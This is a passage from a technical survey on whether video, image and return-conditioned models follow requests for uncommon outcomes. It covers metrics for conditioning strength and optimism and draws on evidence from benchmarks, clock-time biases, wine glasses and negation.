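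In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) found that several such models hardly responded to the request on HalfCheetah. On the single-policy data, Decision Transformer's typical error was 29.2 and its usual score is 42.6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that scored 42.6 every time would have an error of about 30, while one that met every request up to 42.6 and then leveled off would have an error of about 25. The observed error is closer to that of the policy that doesn't respond to the request. Such a policy reproduces the typical result in its data, which here is mediocre, so it scores too high when the request is for a poor run and too low when it is for an excellent one.

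A real preference for success can come from the training objective instead. Some variants of Decision Transformer learn partly by adjusting their actions to raise a predicted score. Yang and Zhang report that these variants often drift towards high-scoring behavior regardless of the request. Two of the variants had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8 across nine datasets, compared with 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. A video generator tuned towards clips that people or automatic judges prefer might acquire a success bias in the same way, even if its original training data were balanced.

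Requests for low returns may also be harder to meet because there are many ways to do badly. When Yang and Zhang removed one component of their training method, the errors grew mostly at low targets. They suggest that low-return behavior takes many forms with similar scores, which gives the network a weak, noisy signal about which form to produce. Failed lifts vary too, since a hand can miss, slip, crush the carton or let go too soon.

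The term "optimism bias" has an older meaning in this field. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a choice between two actions. The first returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, averaging 0, and the second returns 6 or 4, averaging 5. Asked for a return of 10, a return-conditioned policy picks the first action, because only that action ever returned 10 in the training data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes policies like this, found in earlier work, as ones that "count on luck". This optimism doesn't come from successes being common, since the data in the example come from choosing actions at random. The policy responds correctly to the request but can't control whether the action returns 10 or −10.

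The same example shows why requesting a low return can produce a high one. When the requested return is −10, the policy again picks the gamble, and half the time it receives 10. The policy chooses only the action, and the environment determines the outcome. A video generator produces the outcome too, so chance in the environment can't explain why it shows a successful lift after a prompt describing a failed one.

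## How to measure the strength of a condition

Optimism and insensitivity are separate faults, so they need separate measures. An insensitive model has low *conditioning strength*, which is how much its output distribution changes when the condition changes.

### Scores for succeeding and failing inputs

Xu and colleagues measure both faults using pairs of robot actions. Each pair has one starting situation *x*, an action sequence *a*⁺ that succeeds from there and another, *a*⁻, that fails. Xu and colleagues verify the outcomes by executing the actions in simulation or on a real robot. One of the models they tested gives each sequence a *value* *V*(*x*, *a*), a number that should be higher for actions that succeed. Five measures follow from such scores:

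- The *optimism rate* is the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of succeeding sequences with a value of 0.5 or less, which the threshold wrongly labels as failures.
- The *success–failure gap* is the average difference within *N* pairs: Δ = (1/*N*) Σ [*V*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − *V*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)].
- *Pair-ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the succeeding sequence has the higher score.
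- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen succeeding sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a researcher tests three models on 100 succeeding and 100 failing inputs. The first gives every input a value of 0.9, and the second gives every input 0.1. The third predicts success for 85 of the succeeding inputs and 20 of the failing ones, giving those inputs 0.8 and the rest 0.2.

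| Model | Optimism rate | False alarms | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always success | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always failure | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly right | 20% | 15% | 0.39 | 0.825 |

The useless second model beats the third if we compare them on optimism rate alone. Xu and colleagues found a real case of this on LIBERO-10, one of four task sets they used from a simulated robot benchmark. A released model had an optimism rate of just 2.5% there, but it raised false alarms on 99.7% of the successes, and its AUROC was 0.479.

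The optimism rate can also make a good model look bad. Xu and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and do not assume that a value is a probability of success. If a model gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.6, its optimism rate is 100%, yet a robot choosing the higher-scoring action would always choose correctly.

The meaning of the gap depends on the scale of the scores. A gap of 0.02 may mean perfect separation if all the values lie between 0.50 and 0.53, or very little if they range from 0 to 1. Interpreting the gap also requires verified outcomes. In a test on the simulator RoboCasa, Xu and colleagues computed the gap for 120 modified actions that they hadn't re-executed, so it shows that the model responds to the modification, but not that the modified actions should score lower.

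When the inputs come from different scenes, a model can have a high AUROC without using the action. If most failures come from cluttered tables, for example, a model that gives cluttered tables low scores will have a good AUROC. Pair ranking avoids this because both actions start from the same scene.

A judge of generated clips often records only success or failure rather than a score that can be ranked. The AUROC is then one half plus half the difference between the two success shares, so reporting both shares is enough to determine it. The third model's shares of 85% and 20% differ by 65 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.325 = 0.825.

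Xu and colleagues also tested a video model that outputs no value. They compared its predicted final images with recordings of the real success and the real failure, using a fixed network φ that turns images into lists of numbers:

*s*(*a*) = *d*(*ẑ*(*a*), φ(*y*⁻)) − *d*(*ẑ*(*a*), φ(*y*⁺)).

Here *ẑ*(*a*) is the encoded prediction, *y*⁻ and *y*⁺ are the recorded failure and success, and *d* is the mean squared distance. A positive score means that the prediction is closer to the success. The arm's final position could affect this score as much as the object does, so Xu and colleagues had three people judge the predictions for 15 failing actions without knowing which model had made them. For one model, the distance score counted 13 predictions as successes, and the raters counted 8 by majority vote. For a retrained version, the counts were 6 and 0. The score overcounted successes both times,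 but it showed a similar improvement, with a drop of 7 compared with the raters' 8.

### Sampling the same condition many times

Two benchmarks from August 2026 run a video generator on the same image and prompt with many random seeds to estimate how often it shows each outcome. Their main tests don't specify an outcome, so they measure what a model shows by default.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six image-to-video models on nine scenes whose true odds are known. The scenes include a die roll, a roulette wheel, a ball at a symmetric fork and a Galton board, where a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. Each model generated 32 videos per scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, identified the outcome of each video three times, and the majority answer counted.

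They compared the observed shares *p̂* with the true probabilities *p* using the *total variation distance*:

TV = ½ Σ |*p̂*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.

The distance between a model's outcomes and the correct distribution is the share of probability that would have to move to make them match, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In all 32 videos from Google's Veo 3.1, the die landed on the same face. A fair die lands on that face one time in six, so the distance is 5/6, or 0.83. In the same model's videos of a person reaching a T-junction, everyone turned the same way. By contrast, the readable fork videos from Alibaba's HappyHorse were evenly split between left and right.

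Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos to test, 28 produced outcomes that differed significantly from the true odds. The models usually erred by showing a few outcomes too often, such as the middle bins of the Galton board. But they didn't always favor the most likely outcome. Green should come up on 2.7% of roulette spins, and five of the six models showed it more often, although some of the counts were tiny.

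Small samples inflate the distance. Even 32 rolls of a fair die give an average distance of about 0.16 by the formula in *CaliBench*. Small samples can also make real errors hard to detect. With 32 videos, the significance test reliably detects a bias at the fork only when the distance is at least 0.24, a split of roughly 74 to 26.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo et al., 2026) tested 11 video generators on 50 scenarios, with 50 videos per scenario. In 25 *calibration* scenarios, such as a coin toss, the true probabilities are known. The average distance between these probabilities and the outcome frequencies in a model's videos ranged from 0.205 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super to 0.431 for HappyHorse, with a mean of 0.312. Models that sampled outcomes with the true probabilities would have averaged 0.083 with the same numbers of readable videos.

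In the other 25 *coverage* scenarios, such as a bowling roll, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The score is the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once, and model averages ranged from 42% to 72%. This measure is useful for testing whether a model can depict a failed lift at all, but it can't show that a model never would, because an outcome with a 2% chance per clip has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 clips.

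Both benchmarks also tested requests for a particular outcome. Sadeghi and colleagues added a sentence naming the die face that should end up on top and ran each request with five seeds. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 did best, showing the requested face in 63% of readable videos. HappyHorse showed it in 17%, which is no better than chance. Pu and colleagues made 2,500 such requests to each of four generators across all their scenarios. The generators produced the requested outcome 38% to 58% of the time, counting unreadable videos as misses.

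The die results show a strong default that may not come from unequal frequencies in training. The first frame showed the die's 1 and 5 faces, and when the prompt asked for one of those faces, most models produced it at least 60% of the time. Five of the six models never produced a 6 when prompted for one. Training videos probably don't favor 1 over 6 by much, so the first frame is the more likely cause. The first frame could also do more than the share of successes in training to explain why a model generates a successful lift.

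### Whether the output responds to the condition

The total variation distance can also measure conditioning strength directly by comparing a model's outputs under two conditions. When success and failure are the only outcomes, it equals the difference between the two success rates, which is 0.65 for the mostly-right model.

Some measures don't need outcome labels. *SelfWAM* (2026) uses Action Following, from the benchmark WorldArena, which keeps the first frame and starting noise fixed, changes only the robot's actions, and calculates how different the resulting videos are on average. This measures how sensitive the videos are to the actions, not whether they are physically correct. A video model could score well by moving the arm exactly as commanded, yet show a cup rising every time, even when the gripper never closes.

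The replacement actions should also be realistic, because a model may respond to a bizarre action only because it is bizarre. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) takes them from the same moment in other recordings. This keeps the overall mix of actions the same but breaks the match between each action and its scene.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compare the predicted response with the true one. They run a simulator twice from the same state, once with the original action and once with a slightly changed one. If Δ is the true difference between the two results and Δ̂ is the predicted difference, their error is

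AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

A perfect model has an error of 0. A model that ignores the action predicts no difference, so Δ̂ is 0 and the error is exactly 1. Any constant error in the predicted state cancels out. The method needs exact resets, so for now it works only in simulation.

This measure revealed a weakness that did not show up in ordinary prediction error. Gaggar and colleagues trained one version of a model's prediction network on an expert's demonstrations and another on the same kind of data with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted the state about equally well, but the second was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action on a pushing task and 48% better on a peg-insertion task. In a related result, *AnyGoal* (2026) found that models responded less to substituted actions in situations where the goal had left the training policy little choice of action.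 Both results fit the proof by Xu and colleagues that a model can ignore the action without losing accuracy when each situation comes with only one action.

A measure of sensitivity also counts responses to the wrong feature. Pu and colleagues changed scenes in ways that should alter the odds, such as tilting a pencil before it falls, and in ways that shouldn't, such as placing a sign that names an outcome beside a Galton board. Models often responded too little to the first kind of change, and the irrelevant text shifted their results. A single word in a failure prompt could therefore change a model's output even if the model hasn't learned what the whole sentence describes.

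### Information between condition and outcome

*Mutual information* expresses conditioning strength in bits, as the average amount that knowing the condition *y* reduces uncertainty about the outcome *o*:

*I* = Σ *p*(*y*) *p*(*o* | *y*) log₂ [*p*(*o* | *y*) / *p*(*o*)],

where the sum runs over every combination of condition and outcome. With equal numbers of success and failure prompts, the maximum is 1 bit. The always-success and always-failure models both score 0, and the mostly-right model scores 0.33. If the milk-carton experiment produced 95 lifts from 100 success prompts and 60 from 100 failure prompts, the result would be 0.14 bits. A model that showed the opposite of every request would score a perfect 1 bit, so mutual information can't replace the optimism rate.

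The logarithm in this formula also measures the effect of a single request. When the prompt didn't specify a face, the die came up 2 in one of 32 Seedance videos. When the prompt asked for a 2, it came up 2 in three of five. The request made a 2 about 19 times as likely, which is log₂ 19.2, or 4.3 bits. It also raised the odds of a 2 from 1:31 to 3:2, a factor of about 46. If the phrase "but failed" had as strong an effect, it would be enough to overcome a 19-to-1 majority of successes. The counts are very small, though, and a second unrequested 2 would have lowered the result by one bit.

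Researchers can estimate the same ratio for one particular clip *x* without generating anything, provided they can run the network themselves. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, use the fact that a diffusion model's error in predicting noise is directly related to the probability of the clip. If the prompt helps the network remove noise from a clip, then the clip is more probable given the prompt. For an ideal network,

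log *p*(*x* | *y*) − log *p*(*x*) = ½ ∫ [*E*(α) − *E*(α | *y*)] dα.

*E*(α) is the average squared error without the prompt, and *E*(α | *y*) is the average squared error with it. The variable α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the clip gets cleaner. For the flow models described earlier, the noise prediction for this formula is the noisy blend plus (1 − *t*) times the predicted direction.

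Suppose a researcher takes a recording of a failed lift, adds noise at four levels, and runs the network with and without the prompt "the robot tries to lift the carton but fails". The numbers in this example are invented.

| α | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 118.0 | 117.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 262.0 | 261.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 410.0 | 409.8 | 0.2 |

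The reductions add up to 1.8, and multiplying by the spacing of 2 and by ½ leaves that total unchanged, so the prompt makes this clip e^1.8, or about 6, times as probable. Much of that increase could come from the words "robot" and "carton". The researcher therefore repeats the calculation for a successful lift from the same start, which the prompt makes twice as probable. Dividing 6 by 2 gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of failure. With 19-to-1 odds for success, a ratio of 3 would produce failures only 14% of the time. A real test would need many pairs of clips, because the ratio for any one pair also depends on incidental details of the recordings.

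Comparing only the errors measured with the prompt would be less reliable. A carton that stays on its plate barely moves, so it may be easier to denoise regardless of the prompt. Subtracting the error measured without the prompt removes that advantage.

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) compares denoising errors directly, so it needs closely matched videos. It uses rendered pairs with the same camera, lighting and objects, in which one video obeys physics and the other breaks a single physical law. The score is the share of pairs in which the model's error on the possible video is no lower than on the impossible one, so a lower score is better. Guessing gives 50%, and the 12 models tested averaged between 43.6% and 60.8%. Denoising error may therefore not favor the possible video, even when the two differ only in their physics.

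Kong and colleagues offer a second estimator, which replaces the difference in errors with the squared difference between the two noise predictions. It is less noisy but never negative, so it would give a positive result even if the word "fails" made a failed lift less probable. Trained networks are not ideal, so neither estimator is certain to give an upper or a lower bound.

In a test of matching images to captions that describe how objects relate, Kong and colleagues' second estimator chose the right caption 69.1% of the time. An earlier method using raw denoising error scored 50%. For a fixed image, raw error ranks captions in essentially the same way as the first estimator, so the first estimator, which preserves direction, may often be too noisy to use on single clips.

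In *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024) compared an estimate of the second kind with two standard scores for how well an image matches its prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts and checked whether the measures ranked them alike. The estimate's agreement with the two scores was 0.4 and 0.68, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. The prompts described static features such as color, shape and position, so the estimate could work less well for the outcome of an attempt.

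For action-conditioned video models, *CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar difference at a single noise level, with and without the robot's actions, and uses it during training to find the parts of the video that depend on the action. Because the noise is added to a recording of the real result, the noisy clip still contains evidence of what the action did. The paper therefore calls the difference a predictive contrast, not the effect of changing the action. If a cup is already visible in the air in the noisy clip, the network needs the gripper command less than when it starts from pure noise.

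### Varying the dose

Another approach is to make the failing action gradually worse and see whether the prediction changes at the right point. Xu and colleagues alter successful demonstrations in several ways, such as letting go too early or tilting the wrist, each at several levels of severity. They execute every version, because a small error may still lead to success. For training data, they keep only the types of error whose real failure rate never falls as severity increases.

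The table shows how often an invented robot succeeds when it releases a cup too early, and how often two invented models predict success.

| Released too early by | Real success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.1 seconds | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.2 seconds | 30% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.4 seconds | 0% | 94% | 10% |

Model A hardly responds to the timing. Model B responds but is too lenient, which a test at 0.4 seconds alone would barely show. The levels must also cover the point where real outcomes change from success to failure. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, three of the four types of error caused failure at every level tried, so those levels couldn't show where success ends.

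For text prompts, changing the guidance scale can vary the strength of the condition. Sadeghi and colleagues did this for Cosmos3-Super's die rolls, using a prompt that left the result open. At scales of 1 and 1.5, the distance from a fair die was 0.17, about what chance alone would produce. It was 0.31 at the default scale of 6 and 0.51 at 9, with the faces 1 and 5 dominating. Stronger guidance therefore strengthened the model's default. It also made the videos easier to read: 66% had a readable result at scale 1, and at least 97% did at scales of 3 and above. A failure prompt could respond differently because it states an outcome for guidance to amplify.

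Pu and colleagues varied the training data instead. They fine-tuned five copies of a larger version of Wan2.2 on videos of falling pencils, changing only the share that fell to the left. They gave each copy two new scenes, one with an upright pencil and one with a pencil already leaning left, and a prompt that didn't mention direction. Each copy generated 50 videos per scene, and the percentages cover only the readable ones.

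| Left falls in training | Upright pencil falls left | Left-leaning pencil falls left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A left-leaning pencil should always fall left. After training only on right falls, the model showed it falling right in 35 of 36 readable videos. When 20% of the training videos showed left falls, the pencil still fell right half the time. This is direct evidence that the frequency of an outcome in training can outweigh what a scene implies, but it comes from one narrow task, with fine-tuning data built from only 200 source videos. No prompt stated the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding "the pencil falls left" would have corrected the error.

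### A minimum protocol

A test of whether a model overrides failures needs at least four things.

1. **Matched conditions.** Each failure prompt needs a success prompt with the same scene, objects and level of detail. For robot actions, both sequences should start from the same state. A third prompt that leaves the outcome open shows the model's default. The test also needs many different scenes, because a thousand clips of one carton describe only that carton.

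2. **Many seeds.** Every condition should use the same list of seeds and the same settings. If 10 of 32 clips from a failure prompt show success, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 49%. With 30 of 100 it narrows to between 22% and 40%.

3. **A verified true outcome.** For robot actions, someone has to execute both sequences and record what happens. A prompt with an implied failure needs a physical check that the attempt really would fail.

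4. **A judge checked on both outcomes.** People should label a sample of clips that show success and a sample that show failure, without seeing the prompt or the judge's answer. Overall agreement can hide a one-sided error. If 95% of the clips show success, a judge that always answers "success" agrees with people 95% of the time.

Agreement between an automatic judge and people also depends on how clear the clips are. Pu and colleagues' judge matched the majority of seven people on 81.3% of the videos where both gave a clear answer. It matched them on 91.7% when at least six of the seven agreed, but only 58.7% when three or four did. Failed lifts may often be in the second group, since a carton that rises slightly and slips back is harder to classify than one that rises cleanly.

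A researcher who knows the judge's two error rates can correct for them. Suppose the judge labels 80% of real successes and 10% of real failures as successes, and it labels 38% of the clips from failure prompts as successes. The corrected success rate for those clips is (38 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 40%. If the judge had labeled only 10% of them as successes, the corrected rate would be zero, and every apparent override would be a labeling error.

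Clips with no readable outcome need their own column because leaving them out can change the override rate. If 100 clips from a failure prompt include 30 successes, 40 failures and 30 unreadable outcomes, the override rate is 43% among the readable clips, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

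## Image generators asked for the uncommon version

A prompt for a still image can conflict with what photographs usually show, just as a prompt for a failure can conflict with what robot recordings usually show. Still images are easier to study because they involve no motion and take little compute to generate. Clocks are an especially good test because they can show 720 different times to the nearest minute. A model's errors should scatter across the dial if it is bad at placing clock hands, but many of them should show the time clocks usually show in photographs if a learned habit overrides the request.

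### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and image generators tend to draw the same time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured this tendency in 52 image models on one commercial platform. Each prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row, and only the request about the time changed. There were four versions:

1. No time.
2. The times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
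3. A description of the hands, such as "the minute hand points exactly at the 7".
4. The same description plus a drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places. A script produced the drawing, without any generative model.

When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then tried all four versions on 20 current models, though two of the models could not take a drawing as input.

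| Request to the 20 current models | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Share of single clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | (no correct answer) | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hands described | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Hands described, plus drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Two AI models read the clocks in 1,799 images, including those from a pilot study and a repeat on a second platform, without knowing which request had produced each image. In the main study they agreed on 96% of the clocks, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. AI models often misread clocks, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the agreed readings by eye, so some shared errors may remain. The repeat covered 12 of the 20 image generators, and their results were much the same as on the first platform.

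The errors cluster at 10:10. When prompts gave the time in digits, 309 of 540 clocks were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Hands placed at random would meet Cazzaniga's definition of 10:10 only about 1% of the time.

Three models account for 81 of the 136 clocks that showed 10:10, though. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at that time, whether the prompt gave no time, gave one in digits or described one. Among the other 17 models, 55 of 228 wrong clocks (24%) showed 10:10. That is still far above chance, but the habit doesn't explain the other three quarters of their errors. Other errors look more like trouble with geometry. Across all 20 models, 26 clocks had the hour and minute hands swapped, 14 had overlapping hands, and 123 showed some other wrong time.

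A model's habit of drawing clocks at 10:10 only weakly predicted how well it drew a requested time. Without a requested time, Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10, yet it got every clock right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 drew only 6 of 27 at 10:10 by default, but produced no fully correct image from digits. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the number of default clocks at 10:10 and the number of correct images from digits is −0.24. It becomes slightly positive without the two GPT models, which have a weak habit and made no errors. This agrees with the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which an instruction the model has learned well can outweigh a strong default.

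### Where the requested time gets lost

In six images from Cazzaniga's pilot study, the requested time appeared on the clock as text while the hands stayed at 10:10. One model printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the date windows of three watches. Since the times appeared in the images, the text encoder must have preserved them, and the failure came later, in converting each time into angles for the two hands.

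Describing the angles of the hands did not help. The share of fully correct images was 4 percentage points lower than with digits (95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher). This matters for the milk-carton case, where one way to test whether the model understood "failed" was to replace the word with a visible event. Even if that replacement didn't help, the model might have understood "failed", because a concrete description can be just as hard to turn into a picture.

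Many of the models can render the requested times when given the drawing. MAI Image 2.5 went from zero correct images out of nine without it to nine out of nine with it. This fits the version of the frequency claim in which a model can depict the rare outcome but is biased toward the common one. It doesn't fit Krea 2, which produced no correct images even with the drawing. The drawing also changed the task, because copying an angle from a picture is different from working it out from words. Some models also copied the drawing's flat, simple dials, which may be easier to draw correctly.

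Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, also tallied the clock times that models drew, but their prompts did request particular times. The most frequent time was still 10:10 in all four models they tabulated. It made up 48.0% of the readable clocks from Flux.2, 47.0% from Google's Nano Banana, 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 26.2% from Flux.1. The Nano Banana figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000 each.

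Most of the clocks that did not show 10:10 were also wrong. In the main accuracy test, which covered Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, less than 1% of each model's clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. According to the automatic readers, the hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, as expected if their positions were unrelated to the requested time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, which appear in both sets of results, are therefore insensitive to the requested time as well as biased toward 10:10.

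A second task had the same result, though it had no single dominant default. Güzelant and colleagues asked for images of a fraction of a round object, such as a pizza with only 25% of its area visible. The models often drew a whole pizza or an ordinary slice. The rank correlation between the requested and drawn fractions was almost exactly zero for all four models.

Güzelant and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 clock images in which 10:10 was less than half as common as the average time. With the time written in the prompt as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. Their own method, applied to the same model, replaces the written time with a numerical encoding of each hand's angle. During training, it restricts each encoding to the part of the image that contains that hand. This raised accuracy to between 63% and 78%, depending on the automatic clock reader used for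 scoring. Without the restriction, accuracy was only about 10%.

So changing how the time entered the network worked where training the model on a more even mix of times did not. The original training data may still be a cause, because ten thousand images are few compared with the number the model had already learned from, and we can't tell from a low accuracy whether the remaining errors still clustered at 10:10. But the result weakens the idea that rebalancing the examples will by itself make a model follow a rare request.

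### Full wine glasses and four-eared rabbits

For a while, the best-known example of a default overriding a prompt was the full wine glass. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, and image generators drew them that way even when users asked for a completely full one. In July 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* reported that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed, while GPT-4o drew glasses that were almost full or sometimes full to the brim. Changing the wording to "filled to the brim" made no difference. The post promotes Rapidata's service, which provides human feedback on AI outputs, but the sample images support its description.

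Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) described a full glass that a Reddit user had made with GPT-4o soon after the tool's launch in March. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a later post calls the problem resolved and attributes it to the older DALL-E model. These accounts show that the failure is not permanent, but none gives a success rate, so it is unclear from them how often current models still fail.

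In one of Rapidata's experiments, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with feedback drew completely full wine glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer. People usually pour beer close to the rim, so a full glass of beer is a familiar picture. This suggests the model had learned to draw a high liquid level but had trouble combining it with wine.

An image generator can also repeat an error after being corrected. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) asked ChatGPT for a rabbit with four ears and got one with two. Davis pointed out the mistake, and ChatGPT produced another two-eared rabbit, with a message announcing "four long ears as requested". As with the times printed on the watches, only the text matched the request. But photographs of four-eared rabbits hardly exist, so we can't tell from this example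 whether the model was biased toward two ears or had never learned to draw four.

Larger benchmarks include similar requests. *MMMG* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 55 tasks, one of which asks for a scene without an object that normally belongs in it, such as a snowman without a carrot nose. Others ask for objects with uncommon attributes or in uncommon relations. The best image generator tested, OpenAI's GPT Image, averaged 70.7%. That average also covers tasks such as counting, writing text and adding a solid border, so it doesn't measure how often the model defaults to the common version. Benchmarks that report only whether an image was right don't distinguish that error from others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that its rejected images included ambiguous and poor-quality pictures as well as ones that reverted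 to familiar features.

### Stating the unusual outcome, or only its cause

The difference between a stated and an implied failure has a close parallel in image generation. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 sets of three prompts about laws of nature and society. The first prompt in each set follows the ordinary law. The second changes the law and describes what the picture should show as a result. The third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. In an invented example, the second prompt might be "Ice is heavier than water and lies at the bottom of the glass," and the third just "Ice is heavier than water."

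All 14 models did worse when the law changed, and worse still when the prompt left out the result. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, that Gemini-3-Pro gave four of them.

| Model | Ordinary law | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
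| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which sets a model's other two scores in a set to zero if it scores below 0.5 on the ordinary prompt. This penalizes weaker models most. The rest could come from a tendency to draw the ordinary result or from difficulty drawing the unusual one, and the scores don't record how many wrong images showed the ordinary result.

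Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models to find the cause. In one, they reduced the scenes to simple symbols and compared ordinary rules with altered ones, such as gravity that pulls sideways. The models scored 0.19 to 0.61 even with the ordinary rules, and no score fell by more than 0.12 when the rules were altered. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in applying any rule, including the ordinary ones.

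Another test left out the rules and asked for pairs of things that rarely appear together. Scores were only somewhat lower for these rare pairs, between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with between 0.92 and 0.99 for common ones.

The third test replaced the names of objects and attributes with descriptions, in case the names triggered familiar images. This raised every model's score by 0.01 to 0.09. Lei and colleagues conclude that associations with particular words contribute to the failures but are not their main cause. So when a video model does not show an implied failure, the cause may be poor physical reasoning, even if the result matches the most common outcome.

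### Asking for something to be absent

The phrase "but failed" works much like a negation because it denies the result that the rest of the sentence suggests. Image generators handle negation badly. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 900,000 images in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They paired each negated prompt with a positive one and measured how much the negation changed the result. Their sensitivity score stayed below 0.038 for the open models and reached about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, a score they still regard as low. Usually, the models included the unwanted object, such as a lamp in response to "a desk without a lamp".

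The image generator may add the lamp because desks in photographs often have one, or because it mostly matches words to objects and the prompt contains the word "lamp". Comparing the negated prompt with plain "a desk" would help separate these explanations. If lamps appeared more often with "without a lamp" in the prompt, mentioning the lamp would be contributing to the error. The same two explanations apply to the carton prompt, which contains the verb "lift".

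Some of the problem starts in the text encoder. Many image generators have used CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching images to captions. *SpaceVLM* (2025) changes only the encoding of the prompt, removing the part that corresponds to the negated object. On 107 negated prompts, this improved the accuracy of the image generator GALIP by up to 37% over the baselines. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) also works on the text encoding and reports improvements for several diffusion models, including FLUX.1. Changing the encoding would not help if an image network's defaults were too strong to override. Wan2.2 uses a different encoder, so these results make it plausible that its encoding lost the instruction to fail, but they don't show that it did.

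Captions may explain why encoders and image networks learn negation poorly. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram, 2025) points out that captions usually list what is in a picture, not what is missing. Someone who photographs an empty shelf seldom writes "a shelf without any books". Photographs of full shelves are also more common, so a model gets few examples of the empty state and few sentences that describe it.

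Five open image generators received 200 requests for empty or absent objects, such as an empty tumbler, and an automatic judge accepted between 19% and 38% of the images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated images of such scenes, and another AI model discarded those that showed the wrong state. After all five generators were fine-tuned on the remaining 7,600 images, the acceptance rates rose to between 44% and 56%.

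The most informative case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which improved from 38% to 54% after training on a selection of its own images. It must already have been able to draw empty objects at least some of the time, and the training made it do so more reliably on request. But the new images also came with new captions about absence, so the result doesn't show whether the images or the captions caused the improvement. Experiments that change the mix of outcomes in robot data have the same ambiguity.

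### What models draw by default and what they can draw when asked

All of this evidence compares requests with results, so it gives little information about how often anything appeared in training. A few studies have looked at the training data directly, and they are easier to interpret if defaults are separated from errors. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) distinguishes details that a model fills in because the prompt left them open from details that the prompt specified and the model got wrong. The success-prior hypothesis concerns errors, because it applies when the prompt states a failure rather than leaving the outcome open.

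*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures what image generators draw by default and what they can draw on request, using 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes. For each object, it includes plain prompts, such as "a table in a living room", and prompts that name an attribute, such as "a metal table in a living room". A vision-language model scores how strongly each attribute appears in the images.

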